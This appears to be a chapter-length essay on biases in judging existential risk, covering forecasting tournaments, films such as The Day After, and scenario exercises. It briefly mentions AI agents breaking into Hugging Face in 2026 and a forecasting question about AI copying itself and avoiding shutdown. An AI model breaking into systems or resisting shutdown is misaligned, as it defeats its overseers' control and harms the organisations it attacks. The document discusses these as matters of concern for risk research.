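In a study published in 1994, Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler examined what happens when people divide an event into its possible causes. Stanford students considered a person chosen at random from those who die in the United States each year. They either estimated the chance that the person had died of natural causes or gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. They did the same for unnatural causes, divided into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

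| Cause of death | Asked as a whole | Sum of the parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

In both cases the estimates for the parts added up to more than the estimate for the whole. For natural causes, unpacking moved the estimate towards the truth, because the students had rated natural deaths far too low. But they had already rated unnatural deaths four times too high, and unpacking made that error worse. Unpacking can therefore correct an estimate if people have overlooked some causes, but it can inflate the total if they slightly overestimate every item on the list.

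Listing more scenarios can seriously inflate an estimate of existential risk. Suppose an analyst lists twenty ways for humanity to die out and gives each a probability of 1 per cent, because anything lower feels as good as zero. If the scenarios are mutually exclusive, her total is 20 per cent. If she had thought of forty, it would have been 40 per cent. Her total then depends more on how many scenarios she listed than on the actual danger. She could guard against this by dividing survival into as many detailed possibilities as extinction, or by comparing each item with an event whose frequency she knows.

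The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar problem when he asked experts to work through scenarios. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists estimated the chances of different futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan. They then imagined in detail how each future might come about and estimated again. Their new probabilities for mutually exclusive futures often added up to well over 100 per cent. Imagining each future had made it seem more plausible, but the experts had not lowered their estimates for the others to compensate.

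Tetlock called thinkers who draw on many different ideas "foxes" and those who rely on one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but the scenario exercise distorted their judgements more, so an open mind is not enough protection. Scenarios may still have helped the experts notice possibilities such as Quebec voting for sovereignty, which it came within about one percentage point of doing in 1995. But the experts needed to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent before using them as forecasts.

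Dividing an event into successive steps tends to have the opposite effect and lower the estimate. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered six steps by 2070, from the development of sufficiently capable AI to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He initially gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. Raising each of the first five by 10 points gives about 12 per cent, and lowering each by 10 points gives about 2 per cent. Someone who cautiously keeps every step close to 50 per cent will get a low answer from any long chain, even if the danger is real. The method is still valuable because critics can see which step to dispute, but the final figure is much less certain than it looks.

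### Good-story bias and fictional evidence

Bostrom proposed a correction for good-story bias. If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they should lower their confidence in dramatic possibilities and raise it in boring ones. He thought this might increase the estimated total risk as well as redistribute it, because some of the boring possibilities are also disasters.

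Bostrom offered this as a supposition and acknowledged that research on how people misjudge risks was ambiguous. The correction is also difficult to apply. He ranked the deliberate misuse of tiny self-replicating machines, a scenario that would make an excellent thriller, as the most likely cause of human extinction. His ranking may still be right, but the example shows that someone can know about the bias without being able to tell how much it has affected their own estimates.

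Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, made a related objection in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people often began by talking about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots, treating fiction as if someone had observed it happening. But screenwriters choose events because they are exciting, and a story has to settle on one version of them. Marta's wheat comes loose in her fingers, and the author cannot write that this has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, or that nobody knows what would happen.

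Yudkowsky was more worried that a story affects even people who don't believe it. Someone who rejects the idea of a robot army may still start from that idea and adjust it, perhaps by imagining a smaller army, and never consider a danger without robots. On this view, reminding people that a film is fiction does not undo its influence on which possibilities they consider.

Fiction is still worth mentioning, because the title of a familiar film or novel can convey a complicated idea in seconds, as Bostrom's reference to *Brave New World* does. The speaker then has to say which features of the story are relevant, because listeners will otherwise assume that all of them are.

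*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* compares the film *Contagion* (2011) with the COVID-19 pandemic. In the film, the virus kills 25 to 30 per cent of those it infects, often within two days, and society nearly collapses. The real virus was much less deadly and slower to kill. The post recommends more scepticism towards a prediction if it would make a successful film, would mean living in "interesting" times and is supposed to come true within three or four decades.

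All three were true of a warning in 1939 that physicists might soon build an atomic bomb. The test works better on the details of a prediction than on the general danger. *Contagion* correctly showed that a pandemic could disrupt the whole world, but a pandemic of any kind was always more likely than the film's particular version. An analyst can keep the general event and discard details that make the story more exciting but the event no more probable.

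### Charismatic threats

The philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that some dangers have charisma. They borrow the term from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whose followers credit them with exceptional or superhuman powers. Their main example is Skynet, the computer that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. They compare Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public concern than an endangered mole-rat.

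Agar and Vilaça draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, a frightening film about AI may make people worry less about climate change. Agar and Vilaça therefore distinguish two kinds of causes that change how much people worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger. An extrinsic cause, such as a well-acted film, changes how people feel without providing any evidence.

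The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects most of humanity, is an extrinsic cause of worry about fungal pandemics, because it is not evidence about the risk. The real fungi that inspired it do not infect fish, amphibians or mammals. A finding that they had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic reason to worry more.

This distinction is helpful, but it does not show that people worry too much about artificial superintelligence. Agar and Vilaça say they have not estimated how likely it is, and without an estimate nobody can tell how much worry it deserves. A film might even bring people's concern closer to the right level. Agar and Vilaça accept this about *The Day After Tomorrow*, whose plot about sudden climate change scientists do not take seriously. Some evidence about AI has also become stronger since they wrote. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging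 Face, which was an intrinsic reason for more concern about what such systems can do, although it did not show that the systems want to destroy humanity.

Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance" against dangers that nobody has noticed. Before a travel insurer sets a price, it lists the ways a holiday can go wrong, most of them mundane, such as lost luggage. Agar and Vilaça want people from many cultures to make a similar list for humanity before anyone decides how much to worry about each item. Agar visited Tonga in 2019 and was impressed by how differently people there thought about the future, and he and Vilaça fear that Hollywood's worldwide success has narrowed what people imagine. The proposal sensibly separates identifying dangers from estimating them, but nobody has yet shown that a more varied group would identify more real dangers.

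### Dismissing a danger because it sounds like science fiction

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject a danger because it reminds them of a film. Yudkowsky warned about this too. He thought people who never read science fiction were especially prone to dismiss a future as absurd, since they often pictured the future as the present with jetpacks.

A danger's resemblance to fiction is evidence against it only if fiction has covered a larger share of imaginary dangers than of real ones. If novels have covered 30 per cent of each, learning that a danger appears in a novel should not change the probability that it is real. If they have covered 10 per cent of real dangers and 40 per cent of imaginary ones, a danger that had a 50 per cent chance of being real should drop to 20 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates, so "that's just science fiction" is at best a weak argument.

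Rutherford was wrong to call large-scale atomic energy "moonshine", but he based this on the physics of his day, so Szilard could answer him by finding a mechanism. Someone who dismisses a danger only because it resembles a film gives others no mechanism to examine.

### Boring apocalypses

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas think that research on existential risk also concentrates too much on dramatic events. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) they distinguish a hazard, or what does the damage, from vulnerability and exposure. In the cereal example, the hazard is the virus, the vulnerability is every crop's dependence on the same bacterium, and the exposure is the number of people who rely on those crops. A weak virus could cause a terrible famine in a vulnerable world, while a far worse one might do little harm if crops were varied and grain stores were full.

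Stories often concentrate on the hazard, because an asteroid or a hostile machine gives the characters something to fight. Neglected maintenance, shrinking stocks and institutions that slowly lose the ability to respond are harder to dramatise. So is a disaster with several moderate causes. If a drought, a banking crisis and a border dispute each make the next harder to handle, there may be no single moment when anybody could have saved the world. Forster's "The Machine Stops" shows that a good writer can make slow decline interesting, but such stories seem less common than stories about sudden attacks.

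Liu, Lauta and Maas list more causes of existential catastrophe without establishing how probable they are. A danger is not more likely to be real because it is dull, and many slow declines are reversible. Still, their approach makes prevention easier to discuss, since a government can build up grain stocks without knowing which disaster will make them necessary.

Formal forecasting can also leave out slow disasters. The organisers of the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. On the advice of experts, they left out climate change because its effects would be too slow to meet this definition.

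### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than about two years away. The participants estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasons and tried to change one another's minds, with prizes for persuasive explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* presents the main results. The table shows median estimates. In its last two rows, the experts are specialists in the danger concerned.

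| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe of any kind | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but their estimates for extinction through nuclear war differed by about the same ratio, with the experts' figure seven or eight times the superforecasters' in both cases. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Charismatic stories about AI therefore cannot explain the whole gap. The pattern also does not support the idea that concern about one danger displaces concern about others, although a probability estimate is not the same as worry.

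Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side of the debate materially changed the other's views in four months. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon.

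The tournament's design may also have contributed. Participants later complained that written comments were a poor way to discuss complicated subjects and that replies could take more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts were not a representative sample either. About 42 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are concerned about existential risk.

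The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. Eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. The typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent in the concerned group and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the problem, so even this small change was not all due to the discussion.

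Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement well. One important difference was that the concerned participants were willing to give weight to arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more. The sceptics also expected the world to change slowly. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 in the concerned group. The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance of a severe outcome from AI and the concerned group 40 per cent.

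The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

### What the early results revealed

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the original tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across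 four measures of AI progress, experts had on average given a probability of 24.6 per cent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

One superforecaster recalled that many of the others had suspected recent AI progress was more of the hype that had led to past disappointments. That suspicion was reasonable given the field's history of exaggerated promises, but it led them to underestimate AI progress. The participants made the opposite error about climate technology, overestimating how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts, while the actual figure was about 10,000.

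Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but a typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The people who forecast the short-term questions best did not have consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so their success does little to show whether 6 per cent or 1 per cent is the better estimate. The results on AI weaken one argument for low estimates, that powerful AI is a long way off. However, a forecaster who was wrong about how soon AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right that it is unlikely to kill everyone.

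### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it survives, its survival will reveal very little about who was right. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the experts' 6 per cent and the superforecasters' 1 per cent equally likely to be the correct chance of extinction by 2100. Survival had a probability of 94 per cent on the first view and 99 per cent on the second. After seeing humanity survive, this person's confidence in the lower figure should rise only slightly, from 50 per cent to about 51:

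0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.94) = 51.3 per cent

Forecasters of ordinary events can make up for this by answering hundreds of similar questions. A meteorologist who often says "10 per cent" can count how many of those days were rainy. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way because there are no past cases to count.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses how to choose a scoring rule for very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a rare disaster a 1 per cent chance and another gives it 0.01 per cent, and the disaster then happens but leaves survivors. On the Brier score, a common measure based on squared errors that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), both forecasters get about 2, although the first thought the disaster a hundred times more likely. Their logarithmic scores differ clearly, at −4.6 and −9.2, and anyone who had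 called the disaster impossible would get an infinitely bad score. But if the disaster does not happen, the logarithmic scores also barely differ, at −0.01 and −0.0001.

For its long-range questions, the tournament therefore asked participants to predict instead the estimates that other experts and superforecasters would give, which the organisers could check straight away. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of the risks. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and many of them may already have known how the others thought. Rewarding people for predicting a group's opinion also would not reveal a mistake that the whole group shares.

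Estimates of very small probabilities are unstable. Karger and colleagues point out that people tend to give an unlikely event too much weight when a question draws attention to it, and to ignore it otherwise. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing different examples of unlikely events, a 750,000-fold difference. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but the tournament did not test this.

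Some researchers want scoring rules that penalise underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because missing a real danger would be much worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues oppose this because such rules would reward forecasters for exaggerating. They would rather have forecasters report what they believe and then let policymakers decide how much weight to give a small chance of an enormous loss.

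## What films and stories do to public views of risk

Far more people have seen a film about the end of the world than have taken part in a forecasting tournament. When researchers in the early 1980s asked Americans where their ideas about nuclear war came from, many named the media. It is harder to say how a film affects those ideas, because "changed how people saw" a danger can mean several things. If a television company filmed the story of Marta's barn, researchers could measure at least five outcomes among viewers.

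| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Attention | Which dangers have you thought about this week? |
| Knowledge | Why would wheat, rice and maize all fail together? |
| Concern | How worried are you about a world famine? |
| Support for a policy | Should the law make farmers use several strains of the bacterium? |
| Accuracy of belief | What share of the world's cereals depends on one strain? |

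Only the last question requires researchers to compare the answers with the true figure. A viewer might think about famine all week and understand exactly how it could happen, yet oppose the law as firmly as before and guess a share three times too high.

### *The Day After*

The American network ABC showed *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The film follows people in and around Kansas City and nearby Lawrence before and after a Soviet nuclear attack. A surgeon treats the injured until radiation sickness overcomes him, and squatters kill a farmer on his land. In *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, Overpeck (2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, a record for a television film.

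People on both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film *The Day After* to change minds. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head". Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties across the country. The publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria". In a White House memo also titled *The Day After*, written after a preview, Hopkins (1983) warned that the film could significantly affect public opinion. He drafted a five-minute address for President Reagan to give on television just before the film began.

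For *Before and After "The Day After"*, William Adams and colleagues (1984) telephoned people across the country on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before the film and 418 after it. They found no change in support for a mutual nuclear freeze, in opposition to unilateral disarmament, or in views on how likely or how severe a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift favoured Reagan. Before the film, 47 per cent of people declined to say whether he or Walter Mondale, a Democratic candidate for president, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Afterwards, 58 per cent declined.

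The published version of the study, *Before and after the day after* (1986), calls this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect. An 11-point rise is probably too large to be sampling error, but people can decline to blame either man without supporting Reagan's policies.

Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak surveyed households earlier, two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After*, and again after it. *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) reports many more changes. People thought about nuclear war more, changed their estimates of its probability, rated their chances of survival lower and had less desire to survive. They felt less able to do anything about the danger but were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear weapons, especially if they had watched the film.

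The timing of the two surveys may explain part of the difference. Newspapers, schools and campaigners had discussed the film for weeks before it appeared. If this publicity had already affected people, Adams and his team would have missed the effect, because their first interviews took place only hours before the broadcast. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes in people who had not watched the film, which supports this explanation.

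But a longer interval also leaves more time for other events to affect people's answers. That autumn the astronomer Carl Sagan was publicising the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. American missiles were also about to arrive in West Germany. People who skip a film can usually serve as a comparison group, but the film's publicity had reached them too, so researchers cannot separate the effect of that publicity from the effect of the other news.

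In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the film *The Day After*. In one of them, Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that viewers thought about nuclear war more afterwards, particularly if they had less education. Reading about the film in newspapers or discussing it also made people think more about the subject. Viewers became more pessimistic about food supplies, medical care, shelters and the chance of rebuilding the country, and some worried more. Yet neither Feldman and Sigelman nor the other researchers found any effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy.

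Fiske also concludes that the film did not change how likely people thought a nuclear war was, or how much they thought they could do about it. Schofield and Pavelchak's later article contradicts her on both points. There is therefore good evidence that attention rose, beliefs about the aftermath became bleaker and policy preferences stayed much the same, but mixed evidence on whether people came to think war was more likely.

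Even the rise in attention faded after several weeks, and its size depended on how researchers asked about it. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 afterwards. Seeing the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but it did not change how important they thought nuclear war was compared with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad.

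### Why attention rose more than support for a policy

Fiske's explanation is that thinking about a subject usually strengthens the opinions people already have. If supporters and opponents of a freeze both become surer of themselves, a poll that counts only how many are on each side will show no change. A television programme interviewed two politically active families about the film, and their reactions fit this account. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, called the film a slap in the face for complacent people, while the Levys, who believed in deterrence, called it propaganda.

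Support also had little room to grow, because about 77 per cent of Americans already favoured a mutual freeze. If the film had persuaded one in ten of the rest, support would have risen by only 2.3 points. Adams and his team could easily have missed a change of less than about 5 points because their samples were small. Their result is therefore evidence against the mass conversion that campaigners hoped for and conservatives feared, but it does not rule out a small shift.

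The film also gave viewers little reason to prefer one policy over another. Hopkins sketched an alternative plot that he thought would be just as credible, in which the United States freezes its own arsenal, the Soviet Union grows bolder and the same war follows. A viewer could believe everything in the film about burns, fallout and hunger and still favour either a freeze or a stronger deterrent as the best way to prevent them.

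Americans already feared nuclear war before ABC showed the film. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, examined opinion polls from the period and found that expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were falling by the time of the broadcast.

### What Reagan's diary proves

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, before the public saw the film. He wrote in his diary that day that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) quotes these words in an article for the film's fortieth anniversary, also titled *The Day After*, and argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy".

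The rest of the entry suggests the opposite. Reagan wrote that his own reaction was "having to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. In his entry for 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" and say it showed why his government should carry on as it was. George Shultz, the secretary of state, defended the government's policy on ABC straight after the broadcast. Reagan's entry for that day does not mention *The Day After*.

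Reagan's diary is good evidence that he saw the film and that it upset him, because he wrote about it the same day. In both entries that discuss the film, he supports what he was already doing, so the diary is not evidence that the film changed his policy. Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

*The Day After* may still have influenced Reagan later, but so may other events of that autumn. On 18 November he also had a briefing on American plans for a nuclear attack, which he called "most sobering" in his diary. In the same entry he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that his government ought to tell them it had no such intention, and he discussed new channels to Moscow with Shultz. Earlier that month, Soviet forces had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. No series of decisions can be traced to *The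 Day After* as one can to *WarGames*.

### Killer robots

Some campaigners want a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. Both sides assume that the comparison with science fiction does frighten people.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied campaigners and the public separately. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016), she interviewed leading campaigners in depth and observed important campaign events. This is a good way to learn how activists use science fiction, but interviews with activists cannot establish whether the public responds to it. Some activists use it openly. In 2014, for example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published a piece on its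 website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

Carpenter and Kevin Young therefore ran an experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in Good Authority. They tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made people more opposed to them. They also asked people which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about the weapons and half afterwards, to test whether a reminder of such films changed people's answers. Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

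People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but it appeared only among the keenest fans. The experimenters did not decide who became a fan, so the films may not have caused the opposition. People who already distrust military technology may enjoy films in which it goes wrong.

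This is fair evidence against the claim that the phrase "killer robots" causes public opposition. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. However, with about 500 people in each of the two groups, the study could have missed a difference of up to roughly 6 percentage points.

The experiment is weaker evidence that science fiction has no influence on the general public, because nobody watched a film as part of it. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at twelve would bring that memory to the survey whatever name the researchers used. If nearly everyone has already absorbed the same images, a reminder may have little further effect.

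### Dystopian stories and political violence

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction, which is set in oppressive or ruined societies, made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no evidence that these stories reduced trust in politics or people's belief that they could influence it, although critics often suppose that dystopian fiction makes people cynical or passive.

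Jones and Paris measured what people think is acceptable in a political struggle, rather than how likely they think a dystopia is or which law they would support to prevent one, so their result does not fit neatly into any of the five outcomes. A poll about policy could miss such an effect completely. Someone who says in a questionnaire that violence can be justified may also be very unlikely to commit any.

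This finding matters to anyone who wants to use fiction to warn people about tyranny. A novelist may intend to make readers more watchful, but readers may also conclude from the story that the right response to a bad government is to fight it.

### Individual victims and statistics

Researchers have also begun to test stories about AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarises a study, led by Tabi Ward, of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about a danger from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Every story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

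Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading. Concern rose after every story, and it was higher among those who had read about one victim. The difference between the two versions is probably real (p = 0.016), but at about 0.06 points on the rating scale, it would hardly be noticeable in any one reader. On a five-point scale, for instance, it would be 1.5 per cent of the distance from the lowest rating to the highest.

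The comparison between the two versions is the strongest part of the study, because both groups read about the same dangers and answered the same questions. The general rise in concern is harder to interpret because the study had no group that read nothing or read about something else. Part of the rise may have come from participants answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

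Ward and her colleagues attribute the difference to vividness. Readers found the stories about individuals more vivid, and once the researchers accounted for this, the number of victims made no significant difference. (One caption in the summary says the statistical stories were more vivid, which contradicts the results in the text.) But the researchers relied on readers' ratings of vividness and did not vary it separately, so readers who were already more worried may also have found the stories more vivid.

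The most compelling version was about one victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was the only story about an imagined future, while the others came from news reports. Good-story bias would predict this result, but a nerve agent may be more frightening than a biased camera whether or not the story is fictional. The summary does not list human extinction among the dangers, a case where the number of victims matters most and there may be no survivor to tell the story.

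### An audience at Harvard

Other researchers have tested arguments instead of stories, including the research group AI Impacts, which tested arguments about the risks of AI on about 570 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a smaller audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

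About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The table shows that estimates changed more among people who had heard less about the subject. It leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

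| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median rose by much more than the average, from 50 to 70 per cent, largely because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the analysis treated each answer as the middle of its range. A change from 59 to 61 per cent would therefore count as a rise of 20 points. The fall among experts came from only two people.

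The audience was far from typical. Its median estimate before the event was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would be unimpeded. People also chose whether to attend and whether to answer. Of the 129 people who completed the survey before the event, 40 did not complete the one after it. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

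The study of Soares's talk had no comparison group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with a sceptic or an hour of thinking alone. Soares also helped to write the study. It is still reasonable evidence that many newcomers in a receptive audience raised their estimates that evening, but it is not evidence of how long the change lasted or of how fiction affects people's views.

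### Did anyone become more accurate?

None of these studies reports comparing people's beliefs about a danger with a known correct answer. The studies on AI could hardly have done so, because nobody knows the true probability that AI will cause extinction.

Researchers had a better opportunity to test the accuracy of viewers' beliefs with *The Day After*. The film's writer used a detailed 1979 study of the effects of nuclear war by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Researchers could have described one of the attacks in that study, asked viewers about its effects and scored their answers against the study's estimates. Those estimates were uncertain too, but better founded than most people's guesses.

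Viewers' bleaker beliefs may well have been more accurate. Newspapers compared the film with the new research on nuclear winter and reported that the film was not grim enough. But about 70 per cent of Americans already rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor. The film may have moved overly hopeful viewers closer to the truth and those who already expected everyone to die further from it. The average change does not show how many viewers were in each group.

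A past epidemic would make a better test, because doctors know roughly how many patients died. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *Contagion* or a film without a disease, then ask them what share of patients the real epidemic killed. Suppose the true figure is 1 per cent, and the average guess is 3 per cent after the other film and 10 per cent after *Contagion*. The *Contagion* group would probably be more worried about epidemics and might know more about how they spread, but its average guess would be less accurate.

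## Scenario exercises in governments and AI policy

Governments and companies have set up procedures for imagining dangers, with invited participants, rules and written records. Herman Kahn, a physicist who studied nuclear strategy at RAND, did much to start this practice. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he compared wars that would kill between 2 million and 160 million Americans, and guessed that the economy would take one year to recover from the smallest and 100 years from the largest. He and his colleagues called their imagined sequences of events "scenarios", a word they took from the film industry.

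Kahn wanted a scenario to show exactly how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each participant could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. In the invented cereal famine, regulators could refuse in 2031 to approve a single strain of the bacterium, governments could build up grain stocks by 2038, and farmers in the first infected valley could burn their fields in 2040. Each choice is a branch, where the story could go another way. Even someone who doubts that the famine will happen can learn from the branches which decisions would matter.

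Kahn also described a Doomsday Machine, a computer that would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union attacked. It would deter an attack almost perfectly, yet he expected everyone to reject it, which shows that people want more from a weapon than deterrence. Kahn used the idea well but was not the first to notice the danger, since Szilard had publicly warned in 1950 of a bomb that could kill everyone.

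### Scanners, novelists and literary scholars

Later methods differ in who does the imagining and in whether anyone has to act on the result.

| Method | Who takes part | How they choose what happens | What they record | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scan in conservation | About two dozen specialists | Two rounds of scoring | A list of 15 issues | Nobody has to |
| Red Team Défense, France | Science fiction writers and illustrators | Writers propose, officers and academics criticise | Illustrated scenarios, some secret | The armed forces, mostly in private |
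| Project Cassandra, Germany | Literary scholars | They look for tension in existing novels | A risk score for a region | Nobody has to |
| Arizona State University's story method | Writers, artists and experts | Small teams agree on a future | Stories, pictures and essays | Experts, in their essays |
| Intelligence Rising | Players in the roles of leaders | Players act, and a facilitator or dice settle the results | The final state of the world and any disagreements | Players, during the game |

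Horizon scanning has the best record of the five, because each list is short and has a date. The conservation scientist William Sutherland has organised a scan every year since 2009. Each specialist suggests issues that colleagues may not know about, and the group scores them, discusses a shortlist and scores it again. In 2019 Sutherland and colleagues checked what had become of the first 15 issues. Five, including microplastic pollution, had become important; six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

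That is good evidence that a panel can pick out issues before they become prominent. It is weaker evidence that a panel can discover them, since marine scientists had been publishing on microplastics for years, and the review did not count the important issues that the panel had missed. Avin adds that results depend heavily on which experts take part, and that official exercises of this kind tend to avoid subjects with great uncertainty or disagreement. This could exclude new existential risks, which are usually both uncertain and disputed.

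France's defence ministry set up Red Team Défense in 2019 and asked writers to imagine threats to the country between 2030 and 2060. In one published scenario, stateless people form a pirate nation and threaten the spaceport in French Guiana. The ministry kept other scenarios secret in case they gave an enemy ideas. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the writers thought of anything the ministry's own analysts had missed.

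In Germany, the defence ministry paid for Project Cassandra, in which Jürgen Wertheimer and other literary scholars at the University of Tübingen looked for signs of coming conflict in novels and in how countries received those novels. They scored books on factors such as censorship, prizes and public scandals. The team later said it had identified Algeria and Azerbaijan in advance, and Azerbaijan went to war with Armenia in 2020. Diplomats already knew both countries were trouble spots. Judging the method would also require a list of regions that scored high but stayed peaceful.

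### Arizona State University's story method

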